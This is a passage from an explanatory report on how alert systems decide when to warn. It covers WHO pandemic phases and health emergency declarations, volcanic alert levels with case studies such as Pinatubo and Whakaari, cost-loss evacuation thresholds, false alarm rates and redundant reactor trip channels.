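In June 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, accused WHO and European health authorities of wasting large sums of public money and causing unjustified fear. It also criticized the secrecy around WHO's advisers and their possible ties to drug companies. Some critics also alleged that WHO had rushed into phase 6 to trigger the vaccine contracts.

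WHO replied that the pandemic was real and that industry had not improperly influenced its decisions. Chan wrote that commercial interests had never played a part in her own decisions.

Fineberg's committee, which reported in 2011, found no evidence of malfeasance or commercial influence. WHO had set up the committee at Chan's suggestion, which might raise doubts about its independence, but it had access to internal documents and interviewed prominent critics, including Paul Flynn, who had led the Council of Europe's inquiry. The timing also counts against the allegation, because WHO waited for undeniable evidence of sustained community spread in several regions before declaring phase 6. The commentary in the *Bulletin* puts the declaration several weeks after the virus met the classical definition of a pandemic, and attributes part of the delay to the link with vaccine production. If that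 is right, the contracts made WHO slower to declare phase 6, because the declaration would commit governments to spending money.

The committee did find that WHO had given its critics reason for suspicion. One WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. WHO changed the wording without explanation while the outbreak was growing. It also kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until August 2010, when it disclosed that five of them and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. When Chan moved from phase 4 to phase 5, she consulted only three of the Emergency Committee's officers.

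Fineberg's committee recommended cutting the scale to three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic. The committee still defined a pandemic by its spread, but wanted WHO to regularly publish estimates of severity, with their uncertainty, based on figures such as hospital admissions and deaths. It also recommended practising these estimates on seasonal flu every year so the method would be ready for the next pandemic.

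### Four phases from 2013

In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The alert phase starts when a new influenza subtype has infected people, and the transition phase covers the return to normal as the global risk falls. WHO now chooses the phase by assessing global risk, including the severity of the disease, and no longer needs to count countries or regions.

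The larger change was to separate the global phase from national action. In explaining the new guidance, WHO describes the phase as an average of the situation in all countries, so during the alert phase one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing. Under the guidance, each government should decide what to do based on its own assessment of its risk. The separation is incomplete because declaring a pandemic can still bring contracts and regulations into effect.

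This avoids the trouble Britain had in 2009, but it depends on governments being able to assess their own risk, and many could not. When Fineberg's committee reported, 128 of 194 countries had answered a WHO questionnaire on the abilities they were legally required to develop, such as detecting and reporting outbreaks. Only about 10 percent of those that answered had fully developed them.

### A legal alarm with two settings

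The phases apply only to influenza. For health threats in general, WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern, a legal alert established by the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties. The Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

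Countries have to notify WHO of an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, or there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. WHO's Director-General then decides whether it is an international emergency, normally after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Until 2025, the only options were to declare an emergency or not. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, but WHO cannot punish a country that ignores them.

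With only two levels, WHO has to decide how much evidence is enough to declare an emergency, and it has sometimes waited a long time. It announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August 8, when West African countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. During a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Emergency Committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019.

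WHO was quicker with COVID-19. The committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, but was divided. It met again on January 30, when there were 83 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and WHO declared an emergency that day. The declaration came in time for governments to act, but many did little until March 11, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no force under the Regulations. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later called February 2020 a lost month.

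The panel has since made a similar complaint about mpox, for which WHO declared emergencies in 2022 and 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the panel argued neglect had allowed a virus known for more than 50 years to spread to 82 countries. Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's mpox report, said that by 2023 there were signs of rising case numbers and a new variant that could spread through sexual contact. WHO did not declare the second emergency until August 2024. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, considers any emergency declaration too late for many people and wants more spending on local health workers who can stop outbreaks where they start. The declaration still had some value because it mobilized resources.

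### Proposals for an intermediate level

After the West African epidemic, the panel that assessed WHO's response proposed an intermediate level that could bring in international help earlier. In 2016, a review of the Regulations proposed a similar level, called an International Public Health Alert. When the Emergency Committee split over whether COVID-19 was an emergency in January 2020, it also asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. A 2021 review suggested a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events that needed an urgent international response but did not amount to an emergency.

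An extra level would give officials an option between silence and the full alarm. However, it could lead to the same travel bans on countries that report outbreaks, which would give them a reason to report late. It would also need its own response, or it would repeat a fault of the 2009 phases, which had more levels than distinct actions.

Governments finally added a level above the existing emergency. The amended Regulations, which they adopted in June 2024 and which took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025, created the "pandemic emergency". It is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

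- It has spread widely to and within multiple countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action across the whole of government and society.

These conditions improve on phase 6 in two ways. WHO can act on a high risk of spread before the spread happens, and it has to consider the burden on hospitals and society as well as geographic spread. But the new level doesn't cover an outbreak that is not yet serious enough for an ordinary emergency, which is the gap the earlier proposals tried to fill.

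### Ebola in 2026

WHO applied the amended rules in May 2026 to an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. On May 17, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus ruled the outbreak an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. At the time, the Congolese province of Ituri had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

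Tedros acted on signs that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed count. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. Two travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other had also tested positive in Uganda's capital within 24 hours. That would have been unlikely if few people had been infected.

He was also the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the Emergency Committee, according to *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026). The Regulations allow this when the affected countries agree that there is an emergency. The committee met two days later and supported both rulings (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). WHO then matched its recommendations to each country's situation. It rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere, which added some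 gradation to a yes-or-no alarm.

The two days saved were small next to the time already lost. Anderson reports that WHO officials thought the outbreak had started a couple of months earlier, about as long as H1N1 had circulated before phase 4. Ituri was at war, and health workers mistook the early symptoms for malaria or typhoid. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could test for this species of virus. The routine test was designed for a more common species and could not detect this one, so a negative result gave false reassurance.

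The outbreak in Congo kept growing after the declaration. When the committee met again in August, it noted that Uganda had detected no new cases since July 16 but called the epidemic's rapid growth in Congo a grave concern, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Tedros again ruled that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. By November 17, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but none since early November. More than half of the most recent deaths in Congo had occurred outside treatment centres, and WHO considered worsening insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

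## Setting volcanic alert levels on uncertain signs

Volcanologists can monitor a restless volcano continuously, which health officials could not do with a new influenza virus. But nobody can calculate the reading at which a volcano will erupt, so volcanologists have no equivalent of a reactor's analytical limit. They set alert levels by interpreting signs that are often not followed by an eruption.

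### Ground levels and aviation colours

The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses four alert levels for people on the ground and a colour code for aircraft. The table summarizes the definitions in *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert-Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006).

| Ground level | Aviation colour | State of the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity, no eruption |
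| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background |
| Watch | Orange | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption that poses limited hazards (for aircraft, little or no ash) |
| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected (for aircraft, one with significant ash) |

The ground and aviation alerts usually change together, but they can differ when the hazards do. Lava flowing towards a town might justify a ground warning while the aviation colour stays at orange because there is little ash. A huge ash cloud away from inhabited areas might justify red for aircraft but only a watch on the ground.

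The colour code was created after a near-accident in December 1989, when a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, and lost power in all four engines. It fell 4 kilometres before the crew restarted them, about 1 kilometre above the nearby peaks. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) quotes the head of the Alaska Volcano Observatory, who said that he proposed four colours, his colleagues expanded them to a six-by-six matrix in a meeting, and they afterwards went back to the four colours. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted the code in 2005.

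The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* lists a volcano that appears quiet as "unassigned" rather than normal if it has too few instruments for scientists to confirm that it is quiet. This keeps people from mistaking missing measurements for evidence that there is no unrest.

### Earthquakes, swelling and gas

Rising magma breaks rock, causing swarms of small earthquakes. Moving fluids can also produce lower-frequency earthquakes and a continuous tremor. Magma that collects underground pushes up the surface, and scientists measure the swelling with satellite positioning, tiltmeters and radar. As magma rises, the pressure on it falls and it releases gases. Carbon dioxide tends to escape first and sulphur dioxide later, so an increase in sulphur dioxide can mean that magma is nearing the surface.

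Each of these signs can have another cause. Ordinary faults produce earthquake swarms, and hot groundwater can make the ground swell. Groundwater can also hide sulphur dioxide by absorbing it, as happened before the large eruption of Mount St. Helens in 1980. Scientists therefore trust several signs changing together more than any single sign.

Even when scientists are sure that magma is rising, it may stop. Newhall, in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t*, explains that a strong supply of runny, gas-rich magma favours an eruption, while loss of gas makes magma stiffer and can hold it back. Scientists can observe almost none of this directly, and a small change in the balance can decide whether the volcano erupts.

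A falling reading can also be a bad sign. Earthquakes may die down because the magma has no more rock to break, and gas emissions may drop because the magma has sealed the cracks above it. An automatic rule that lowered the alert whenever gas or earthquakes declined could therefore lower it just before an eruption.

What counts as a high reading also differs between volcanoes. A volcano that erupts every few years may have an open channel through which magma rises with hardly any earthquakes, while at one that has been quiet for centuries, magma has to break through solid rock. Scientists therefore have to judge each reading against the volcano's own record, which may be short or missing.

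### Different national scales

The aviation colour code is the only volcanic alert standard used worldwide. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), explains that ground scales vary because volcanoes, monitoring, language and the meanings people attach to colours differ. Pilots need one code because they cross many countries, but people who live near a volcano mainly need to understand the local scale.

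Countries also use the levels for different purposes. According to Fearnley and Beaven, the US and New Zealand levels describe what a volcano is doing, and others decide how to respond, while Japan's levels specify danger areas and evacuations. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, levels apply to zones and determine who may enter them. Visitors can also misread the numbers, since some countries use 1 for the most dangerous state.

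Some countries have simplified their scales. The United States replaced three ground scales with one in 2006, and New Zealand merged two in 2014.

### Estimating the chance of an eruption

Some observatories estimate probabilities as well as assigning levels. Bayes' theorem gives how much a new sign should change a probability. In an invented example, a volcano has a 1 percent chance of erupting in any month. Its ground swells before 80 percent of eruptions, but also in 5 percent of the months without one. Over 10,000 months there would be 100 eruptions, 80 of them preceded by swelling, and 495 months with swelling but no eruption. When the ground swells, the chance of an eruption is therefore 80 out of 575, or 14 percent.

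That is fourteen times the original chance, but an eruption is still unlikely. If the ground swelled in 20 percent of the quiet months, the chance would be only 4 percent. The value of a sign depends heavily on how often it appears without an eruption following. Scientists often don't publish such episodes, so records of them are poor.

An event tree divides a forecast into steps, such as whether the volcano will erupt, how large the eruption will be and what it will produce. Each step has a probability that assumes the previous one has happened, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of its final outcome. *Construction of probabilistic event trees for eruption forecasting at Sinabung volcano, Indonesia* (Wright, Pallister and colleagues, 2019) describes a tree that American scientists drew up in November 2013 to forecast the next two weeks at Sinabung, which had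 been erupting since September.

The team estimated a 70 percent chance that eruptions would continue. If they did, it gave a 55 percent chance that the largest would be a 2 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), a 25 percent chance that it would be smaller, and a 20 percent chance that it would be larger. The VEI measures eruption size from 0 to 8. The overall chance of continued eruptions with a maximum of VEI 2 was therefore 39 percent (0.70 × 0.55), and the chance of a larger eruption was 14 percent.

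The team based the 70 percent figure on monitoring data, including an increase in sulphur dioxide emissions from 128 to 814 tons a day. For the eruption sizes, it also used Sinabung's geological record and a catalogue of past Indonesian eruptions, 65 percent of which were VEI 2.

Eruptions did continue, reaching at most VEI 2, but they also produced small pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot ash and gas. These travelled up to 3 kilometres. The team had estimated a 5 percent chance that a VEI 2 eruption would produce such flows, and a 2 percent overall chance along that branch. One surprise cannot prove a 2 percent forecast wrong, but small flows had already begun on November 3, so the estimate looks low even without hindsight.

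The numbers in such a tree are less exact than they appear. At Sinabung the scientists agreed on them in discussion, using 70 percent for events more likely than not and 95 percent for those almost certain. On Montserrat, scientists give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For Vesuvius, experts chose thresholds for the monitoring data in advance, and a calculation turns new readings into probabilities. Marzocchi and colleagues have released a Bayesian version of the event tree as software, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*. The Vesuvius method is the closest to a reactor trip because people make the main judgements before the crisis, but these are still judgements about what a reading means.

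### Pinatubo in 1991

The best-known success for volcanic alert levels came at Pinatubo in the Philippines, which had not erupted for about 500 years. In August 1990, residents reported rumbling, ground cracks and a landslide, but investigators from the Philippine volcano agency attributed these first signs of trouble to a recent large earthquake and heavy rain.

On April 2, 1991, steam explosions opened new vents on Mount Pinatubo. The Philippine volcanology agency installed a seismograph, recorded hundreds of earthquakes and recommended evacuating villages within 10 kilometres of the summit, although it did not yet know whether magma was involved. About 5,000 people moved to camps. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes how Philippine and American scientists then tried to understand a volcano that nobody had monitored before.

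The evidence conflicted. One group of earthquakes was 5 kilometres from the summit, and an overseas expert who analysed early data advised that the swarm was not very dangerous. But on May 13 the team measured about 500 tons of sulphur dioxide a day, and over the next two weeks emissions rose tenfold. The scientists took this to mean that magma was rising. (Later researchers suggested that groundwater boiling away could also have let more gas through.)

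On May 13 the team also introduced a scale of five levels, starting at Level 2.

| Date in 1991 | Level | Main reasons | Evacuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 2: probable magma intrusion | Persistent earthquakes and the April explosions | About 5,000 people had moved in April |
| June 5 | 3: eruption possible within two weeks | More earthquakes and ash, a sudden drop in gas, and a false report of new lava | About 10,000 people moved to camps |
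| June 7 | 4: eruption possible within 24 hours | Earthquakes suggesting that magma was near the surface | Zone on the west side extended to 20 km |
| June 9 | 5: eruption in progress | A mistaken report of a pyroclastic flow | Zone extended to 20 km on all sides; about 25,000 people evacuated so far |

On June 10, 14,500 Americans left Clark Air Base. Large explosions began on June 12. By the end of June 14, the recommended evacuation radius had grown to 30 kilometres, and 45,000 to 50,000 people were in camps, not counting those from the base. The main eruption came on June 15.

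Level 3 therefore came seven days before the first large explosion and ten days before the main eruption. That was barely enough time, and the scientists later wrote that "Pinatubo almost overtook us." They had planned to test the communication system on June 8, but events moved too quickly. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports a survey of 234 residents in which 29 percent said they had learned of the danger only when they saw the explosions on June 12.

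The eruption killed between 200 and 300 people, according to Punongbayan and colleagues, though Newhall later put the toll at about 400. Most died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon that arrived at the same time. The scientists had expected ashfall but had not stressed how dangerous it would be when wet. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 lives were saved. USGS's *Evacuees seek refuge* says more than 5,000, which is still many times the death toll.

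Good judgement and luck both contributed. Newhall believes the magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May, and that the scientists could have misread the drop in sulphur dioxide in early June as a sign that it had stalled. Some of them thought the move to Level 5 was premature. The observation behind it was wrong, but the higher level persuaded more people to leave before the explosions. Richard Hoblitt, an American geologist on the team, said in Live Science's *Pinatubo* that the unrest had escalated at about the right pace for people to react.

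The wording also caused trouble. The scientists used "eruption possible within 24 hours" to mean that they could no longer rule one out. When a day passed without an explosion, journalists complained that the prediction had failed. Level 5 was also too broad, since a slow, harmless flow of lava counted as an eruption in progress. In July 1992, new lava inside the crater put Pinatubo back at Level 5 for months, although residents could see no eruption. The agency rewrote the scale that December, replacing "24 hours" with "hours to days" and reserving Level 5 for hazardous explosive eruptions.

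### Steam explosions at Ontake and Whakaari

When Ontake, a popular hiking mountain in Japan, erupted on September 27, 2014, it was at Level 1, the lowest of five alert levels, then labeled "normal". The eruption left 63 people dead or missing. Earthquakes had increased about two weeks earlier, reaching 85 on September 11, but then declined. The Japan Meteorological Agency saw no swelling of the mountain that would have supported a higher level. Tremor began about 11 minutes before the eruption, too late to get hikers off the summit.

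Whakaari (White Island), a volcano in New Zealand, erupted on December 9, 2019, killing 22 of the 47 people on the island. Scientists had correctly raised the alert to Level 2 three weeks earlier because unrest had increased, but tours continued. New Zealand's scale runs from 0 to 5 and reserves Levels 3 to 5 for eruptions, so Level 2 was the highest available for a volcano that was not erupting.

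Both were steam-driven eruptions. Underground water under pressure can stay liquid far above its normal boiling point. If the rock above cracks or a blocked vent gives way, the pressure drops and some of the water flashes into steam, which takes up more than a thousand times as much space. No fresh magma has to reach the surface, so there may be no long build-up of earthquakes and ground swelling. The water may have been close to exploding for months, and the final change can take minutes or seconds.

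A higher alert level at Ontake in mid-September might have kept people away from the crater. But a rule that closed a mountain after every similar earthquake swarm would produce many false alarms, and the next explosion might come without a swarm. A permanent limit on access near a vent can protect people without depending on a forecast.

### A worldwide record of alert levels

Pinatubo, Ontake and Whakaari are famous cases, so they are a poor guide to how alert levels usually perform. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) examined how alert levels changed from 30 days before an eruption until its end, for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

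| Result | Eruptions | What happened to the level |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 75 | It did not rise before or during the eruption |
| Too late | 76 | It first rose after the eruption began |
| Premature | 5 | It rose, then fell again before the eruption |
| Almost | 28 | It rose before the eruption, but not to a high level |
| Timely | 10 | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began |

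Winson and colleagues counted the last two groups, 19 percent of the eruptions, as accurate. Only 5 percent met the stricter "timely" standard. The result is poor, but most of the eruptions were small. Of the 154 eruptions of VEI 2 or less, 3 percent had a timely alert level. Among eruptions of VEI 3 or more, about 30 percent had an accurate one.

The researchers also counted alerts for unrest that ended without an eruption, which they judged appropriate because the unrest was real. These made up a third of all alerts, which implies about 59 cases. Counting them raises the accurate share to 55 percent of alerts issued, but that figure leaves out the 75 eruptions that had no alert. Including those eruptions lowers the share to about 38 percent.

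Those 59 alerts would count as false alarms, like the 2023 levee alert in New Orleans, but an advisory that correctly reports unrest is not a failed forecast. Whether it does harm depends on how people respond.

Alert levels were accurate for 15 percent of eruptions at volcanoes with open vents, which tend to erupt often and gently, and 29 percent at those with closed vents. Closed vents probably did better because magma has to break rock to get out, which produces stronger signs. However, 42 percent of alerts at closed-vent volcanoes came without an eruption, compared with 28 percent at open-vent ones.

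Better monitoring helped as well. Accuracy was 14 percent at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby and 43 percent at those with three or four seismometers and equipment to measure swelling and gas. It was about 50 percent at the most heavily monitored volcanoes, but there were only four of them. These comparisons are rough because the researchers used the latest information on equipment, and some of that equipment may not have been in place when a volcano erupted.

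Winson and colleagues concluded that observatories should raise alert levels more freely, since 151 alerts were missing or late and only five were premature. But the five premature alerts do not include those issued for unrest that never led to an eruption. The study also could not count the times when observatories saw unrest and correctly kept the level low.

### The Alaska record, 1989 to 2017

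*Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (2018) examines 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes using the observatory's own records. Cameron, Prejean and colleagues counted an eruption as forecast if the observatory raised the colour or issued a written notice at any point during the unrest before it. They also checked which instruments were working at the time.

The observatory forecast 7 of 21 eruptions where at least four seismometers were running, and detected the other 14 after they had started. Where fewer were running, it forecast 2 of 32, detected 20 late and issued no notice for 10.

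The instruments worked best at volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. The observatory forecast all four eruptions of VEI 3 or more at these volcanoes when they were monitored, with notice ranging from about 18 hours at Redoubt in 1989 to 130 days there in 2009. It did not forecast the only other eruption at the monitored volcanoes in this group, a small steam explosion at Kanaga in 2012.

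At monitored volcanoes that erupted more often, it forecast only 3 of 16 eruptions. Some of the eruptions it missed were large. Okmok had a dense network of instruments, but clear earthquake activity began less than two hours before its VEI 4 eruption in 2008.

In the Alaska study, the observatory issued a first alert at monitored volcanoes 31 times by raising the colour from green to yellow. An eruption followed in 6 cases and was already under way in 8. In the other 17, either nothing followed or scientists could not be sure there had been an eruption. Cameron and colleagues defined a false alarm more narrowly, as a move to red without an eruption, and recorded only one. It occurred at Mount Spurr in late 1992, when the observatory twice announced that a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours.

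A late alert can still be useful in Alaska because the main danger is to aircraft, which can change course quickly. During the 2016–17 eruption of Bogoslof, the observatory phoned its emergency partners an average of 15 minutes after the start of explosions that sent ash above 7.5 kilometres, according to *Short-term forecasting and detection of explosions during the 2016–2017 eruption of Bogoslof* (2018). Written notices took 30 minutes. A notice that late may still help a plane an hour away, though it would not have helped the hikers on Ontake.

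### Santorini, Spurr and Campi Flegrei in 2025

Three episodes in 2025 showed that the signs are still hard to read. Near the Greek island of Santorini, a swarm of thousands of earthquakes began in late January and reached magnitude 5.3 in February. More than 11,000 people left the island. Scientists disagreed at the time about whether faults or magma were causing the earthquakes. Later analysis pointed to magma moving sideways through the crust, but none erupted.

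Mount Spurr, about 80 miles from Anchorage, erupted in 1992, 19 days after the first notice, but unrest that began there in 2004 ended without an eruption. When earthquakes increased again in 2024, the Alaska Volcano Observatory raised the alert level to advisory that October. In March 2025, after finding more gas, it announced that an eruption was likely within weeks or months, but it left the level at advisory. Anyone who followed only the alert level would have missed this major change in the forecast. The unrest then weakened, and the volcano had not erupted by summer.

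Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic area west of Naples, has been at yellow, the second of Italy's four alert levels, since 2012. The ground there has been rising since 2005, and in 2025 two earthquakes reached magnitude 4.6, the strongest in about 40 years. Newhall notes that volcanologists still disagree about how much of the unrest comes from shallow magma. About half a million people live in the zone the authorities would evacuate before an eruption. Because the level has stayed at yellow for so long, residents cannot tell from the colour alone whether the danger has grown since last year.

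## Weighing false alarms against late ones

If observatories raised volcanic alerts more readily, as Winson and colleagues advise, they would issue fewer late alarms and more false ones. Whether that would be better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how likely the danger is.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a protective action costs C whether or not the dangerous event happens, and prevents a loss L if it does. If the event has probability P, the average loss from not acting is P × L, so acting is cheaper when P is greater than C divided by L.

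In a hypothetical example, evacuating a town below a weak dam costs $2 million and would avoid a $40 million loss if the dam failed. Evacuation is worth the cost when the chance of failure is above 2 divided by 40, or 5 percent. At 10 percent, staying costs an average of $4 million, twice as much as leaving. At 2 percent, staying costs an average of $800,000, less than leaving, so the town does better to stay and keep watching the dam.

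L covers only the loss that acting avoids. If the order came too late to avoid half of that loss, L would fall to $20 million and the threshold would rise to 10 percent. Cheaper actions have lower thresholds. Extra patrols that cost $50,000 and could avoid $5 million of damage are worth sending when the probability is above 1 percent, so it makes sense for the first level on a scale to require only inexpensive actions.

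A low threshold produces many false alarms even when everyone does their job well. If officials evacuate whenever the chance of a flood reaches 5 percent, and their estimates are right, 19 out of 20 evacuations at that threshold will not be followed by one.

### A 10 percent threshold for Vesuvius

*Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) applied the rule to the area around Vesuvius, near Naples. It put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros per person, based on lost economic output.

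To estimate the benefit, Marzocchi and Woo inferred the value of a life saved from a resettlement scheme. The authorities had offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros per person, to move out of the zone nearest Vesuvius. The volcano has had three large eruptions in 2,000 years, and a pyroclastic flow might hit about 15 percent of the surrounding area. Over 40 years, that gives a resident roughly a 1 percent chance of being killed. Paying 8,600 euros to remove a 1 percent risk of death implies a value of 860,000 euros per life, which they rounded down to 800,000.

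They also estimated that an evacuation would save the lives of about 10 percent of the population if the volcano erupted. The benefit is then 80,000 euros per resident (10 percent of 800,000), and the threshold is 8,000 divided by 80,000, or 10 percent.

Marzocchi and Woo noticed in volcanic crisis exercises that some scientists waited for a fairly high probability before calling for an evacuation. They suggest that scientists fear being blamed for a false alarm. A resident, though, might find even a 5 percent chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable.

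The threshold changes with the area at risk. At Campi Flegrei, where nobody knows which vent would open, Marzocchi and Woo divide the map into small squares. A pyroclastic flow would kill nearly everyone still in a square it reached, so they would evacuate any square with more than a 1 percent chance of being hit.

They also consider whether officials should wait for the next bulletin once the probability has passed the threshold. Waiting may avoid an unnecessary evacuation, but it may leave more people in the danger zone when the volcano erupts. When the danger is as likely to rise as to fall, they favor evacuating at once if waiting would trap more than an extra 10 percent of the population. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might trap that many. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* points out that where everyone can leave within hours,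 officials can wait until volcanologists are quite sure.

### Objections to the rule

Many people dislike putting a price on a life, and the price that Marzocchi and Woo use is easy to question. It comes from a resettlement offer, which shows what the authorities were willing to pay for one scheme and is weak evidence of what a life is worth. If the value were 1.6 million euros, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. But any threshold implies a value, even if officials refuse to choose one. With the other figures unchanged, officials who waited for a 50 percent chance of eruption would be valuing a life at 160,000 euros.

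The probabilities may also be wrong. De Natale, Troise and Somma (2020), in *The volcanoes of Naples*, cite the state of eruption forecasting as one reason the risk there is so hard to reduce. More than 3 million people live within 20 kilometres of a possible vent. If an estimate of 12 percent could mean anything from 6 to 24 percent, the rule cannot settle whether to evacuate when the threshold is 10 percent, though it still gives a clear answer when the threshold is 1 or 40 percent. An event that has never happened, such as an intelligence explosion, has no past frequency against which to check the estimate.

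People who decide without writing down probabilities and costs still rely on uncertain estimates, but leave them unstated. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, observe that a few people usually make the decision to evacuate subjectively, with little numerical help. Writing the estimates down at least lets others find mistakes afterwards.

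### Why alarms for rare events are mostly false

When an event is rare, even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms, as swelling ground does at a volcano. Suppose dangerous events occur in 2 percent of periods, and a test catches 90 percent of them but also gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the periods without an event. In 1,000 periods, the test will catch 18 of 20 events and give 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27 percent, will be correct.

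Catching every event would barely raise the share of correct alarms, to 20 out of 69, or 29 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would instead raise it to about 65 percent.

An alarm that is right 27 percent of the time can still be worth acting on. When it sounds, the probability of an event rises from 2 to 27 percent, well above the 10 percent threshold for Vesuvius. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent.

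If officials added a second, independent test of the same quality and acted only when both gave an alarm, the share of correct alarms would rise to 87 percent. But they would catch only 81 percent of events instead of 90, since either test could miss one.

### Two out of four channels

Reactor designers avoid this problem by installing more channels than a trip requires. In some protection systems, signals from any two of four channels trip the reactor, so a false signal from one channel does not shut it down, and it still trips if one or two channels fail to signal.

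The table assumes that each channel has a 1 percent chance of signaling a trip when none is needed, and a 1 percent chance of failing to signal when the reactor needs to trip. It also assumes that the channels fail independently.

| Channels needed for a trip | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of failing to trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
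| Both of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two of four | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |

With two channels, the designers can reduce one error only by increasing the other, but requiring signals from two out of four channels makes both errors much rarer than with a single channel. A needless trip requires at least two false signals, and there are six possible pairs, so the chance is about 6 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0006. A failure to trip requires at least three channels to fail to signal, and there are four possible sets of three, so the chance is about 4 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000004. The fourth channel also lets technicians take one out of service for repair and still require two signals out of three.

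These figures depend heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose one tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects all four, such as a software fault or a technician who calibrates every sensor with the same inaccurate gauge. All four channels would then fail together 1 time in 1,000. The reactor would fail to trip about 250 times as often as in the table, and adding a fifth identical channel would hardly help. Engineers therefore keep the channels' cables and power supplies apart, and may measure two different quantities, such as pressure and temperature, to detect the same accident.

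Shared causes also weaken the agreement between signs at a volcano, since moving groundwater can affect earthquakes, swelling and gas all at once.

### The danger of a needless trip

A needless trip stops the plant from generating electricity for a day or more and carries some risk. Just after the control rods go in, the fuel still produces about 6 or 7 percent of its full heat, because radioactive material in it keeps decaying. In a large reactor that is around 200 megawatts, and pumps and valves have to start or change over correctly to remove it. The sudden change in temperature also strains metal parts.

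In 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tripped successfully, shutting down within seconds of the first fault. About half the core still melted, because a valve stuck open and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water.

Suppose each needless trip has a one in a million chance of damaging the core. A more cautious setting that caused one extra trip a year would have to prevent more than one such accident per million years to make the plant safer. In Arnholt's pressure example, measurement error already had less than a one in ten million chance of making a trip late, if the errors followed a bell curve. Moving that setting further from the danger point would probably make the plant less safe.

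### Guadeloupe, 1976

One of the most expensive volcanic false alarms occurred on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Earthquakes increased for a year before the first steam explosion on July 8, 1976, according to *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014). About 25,000 people fled that day without an official order, and most soon went back.

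Scientists disagreed in public about what would happen next. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the French volcano observatories, played down the risk, while Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific committee, thought a major eruption might be imminent. On August 10, J. Tomblin, a visiting expert from Trinidad, estimated a 25 percent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 percent chance of a large eruption. Together, these estimates give a 12.5 percent chance of a large eruption, just above the threshold later calculated for Vesuvius.

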